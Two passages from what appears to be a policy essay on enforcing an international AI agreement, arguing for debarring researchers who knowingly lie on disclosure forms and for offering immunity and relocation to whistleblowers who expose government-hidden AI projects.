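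Many frontier AI researchers have no grant to lose, so an AI agreement would need a different penalty. Barring a researcher from covered projects for two years would probably worry most engineers more than a fine would. Ordinary criminal law would still apply to theft. The case for a new crime is strongest when a researcher knowingly lies in answer to a direct written question. Charles Lieber was convicted that way, and the approach avoids arguments about what a form meant. Omitting information should not be a crime by itself.

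Criminal penalties for researchers would do almost nothing about a project that a government hides, because that government controls the prosecutors. The penalties might even help keep the project secret. The breakthrough against UBS came from an employee who knew what the bank was doing, and a hidden AI project would probably come to light in a similar way. An engineer who has worked on one for three years without appearing on any list is less likely to tell foreign inspectors if that means confessing to a crime. The agreement should therefore promise such people immunity for their own missing entries and somewhere safe to live.
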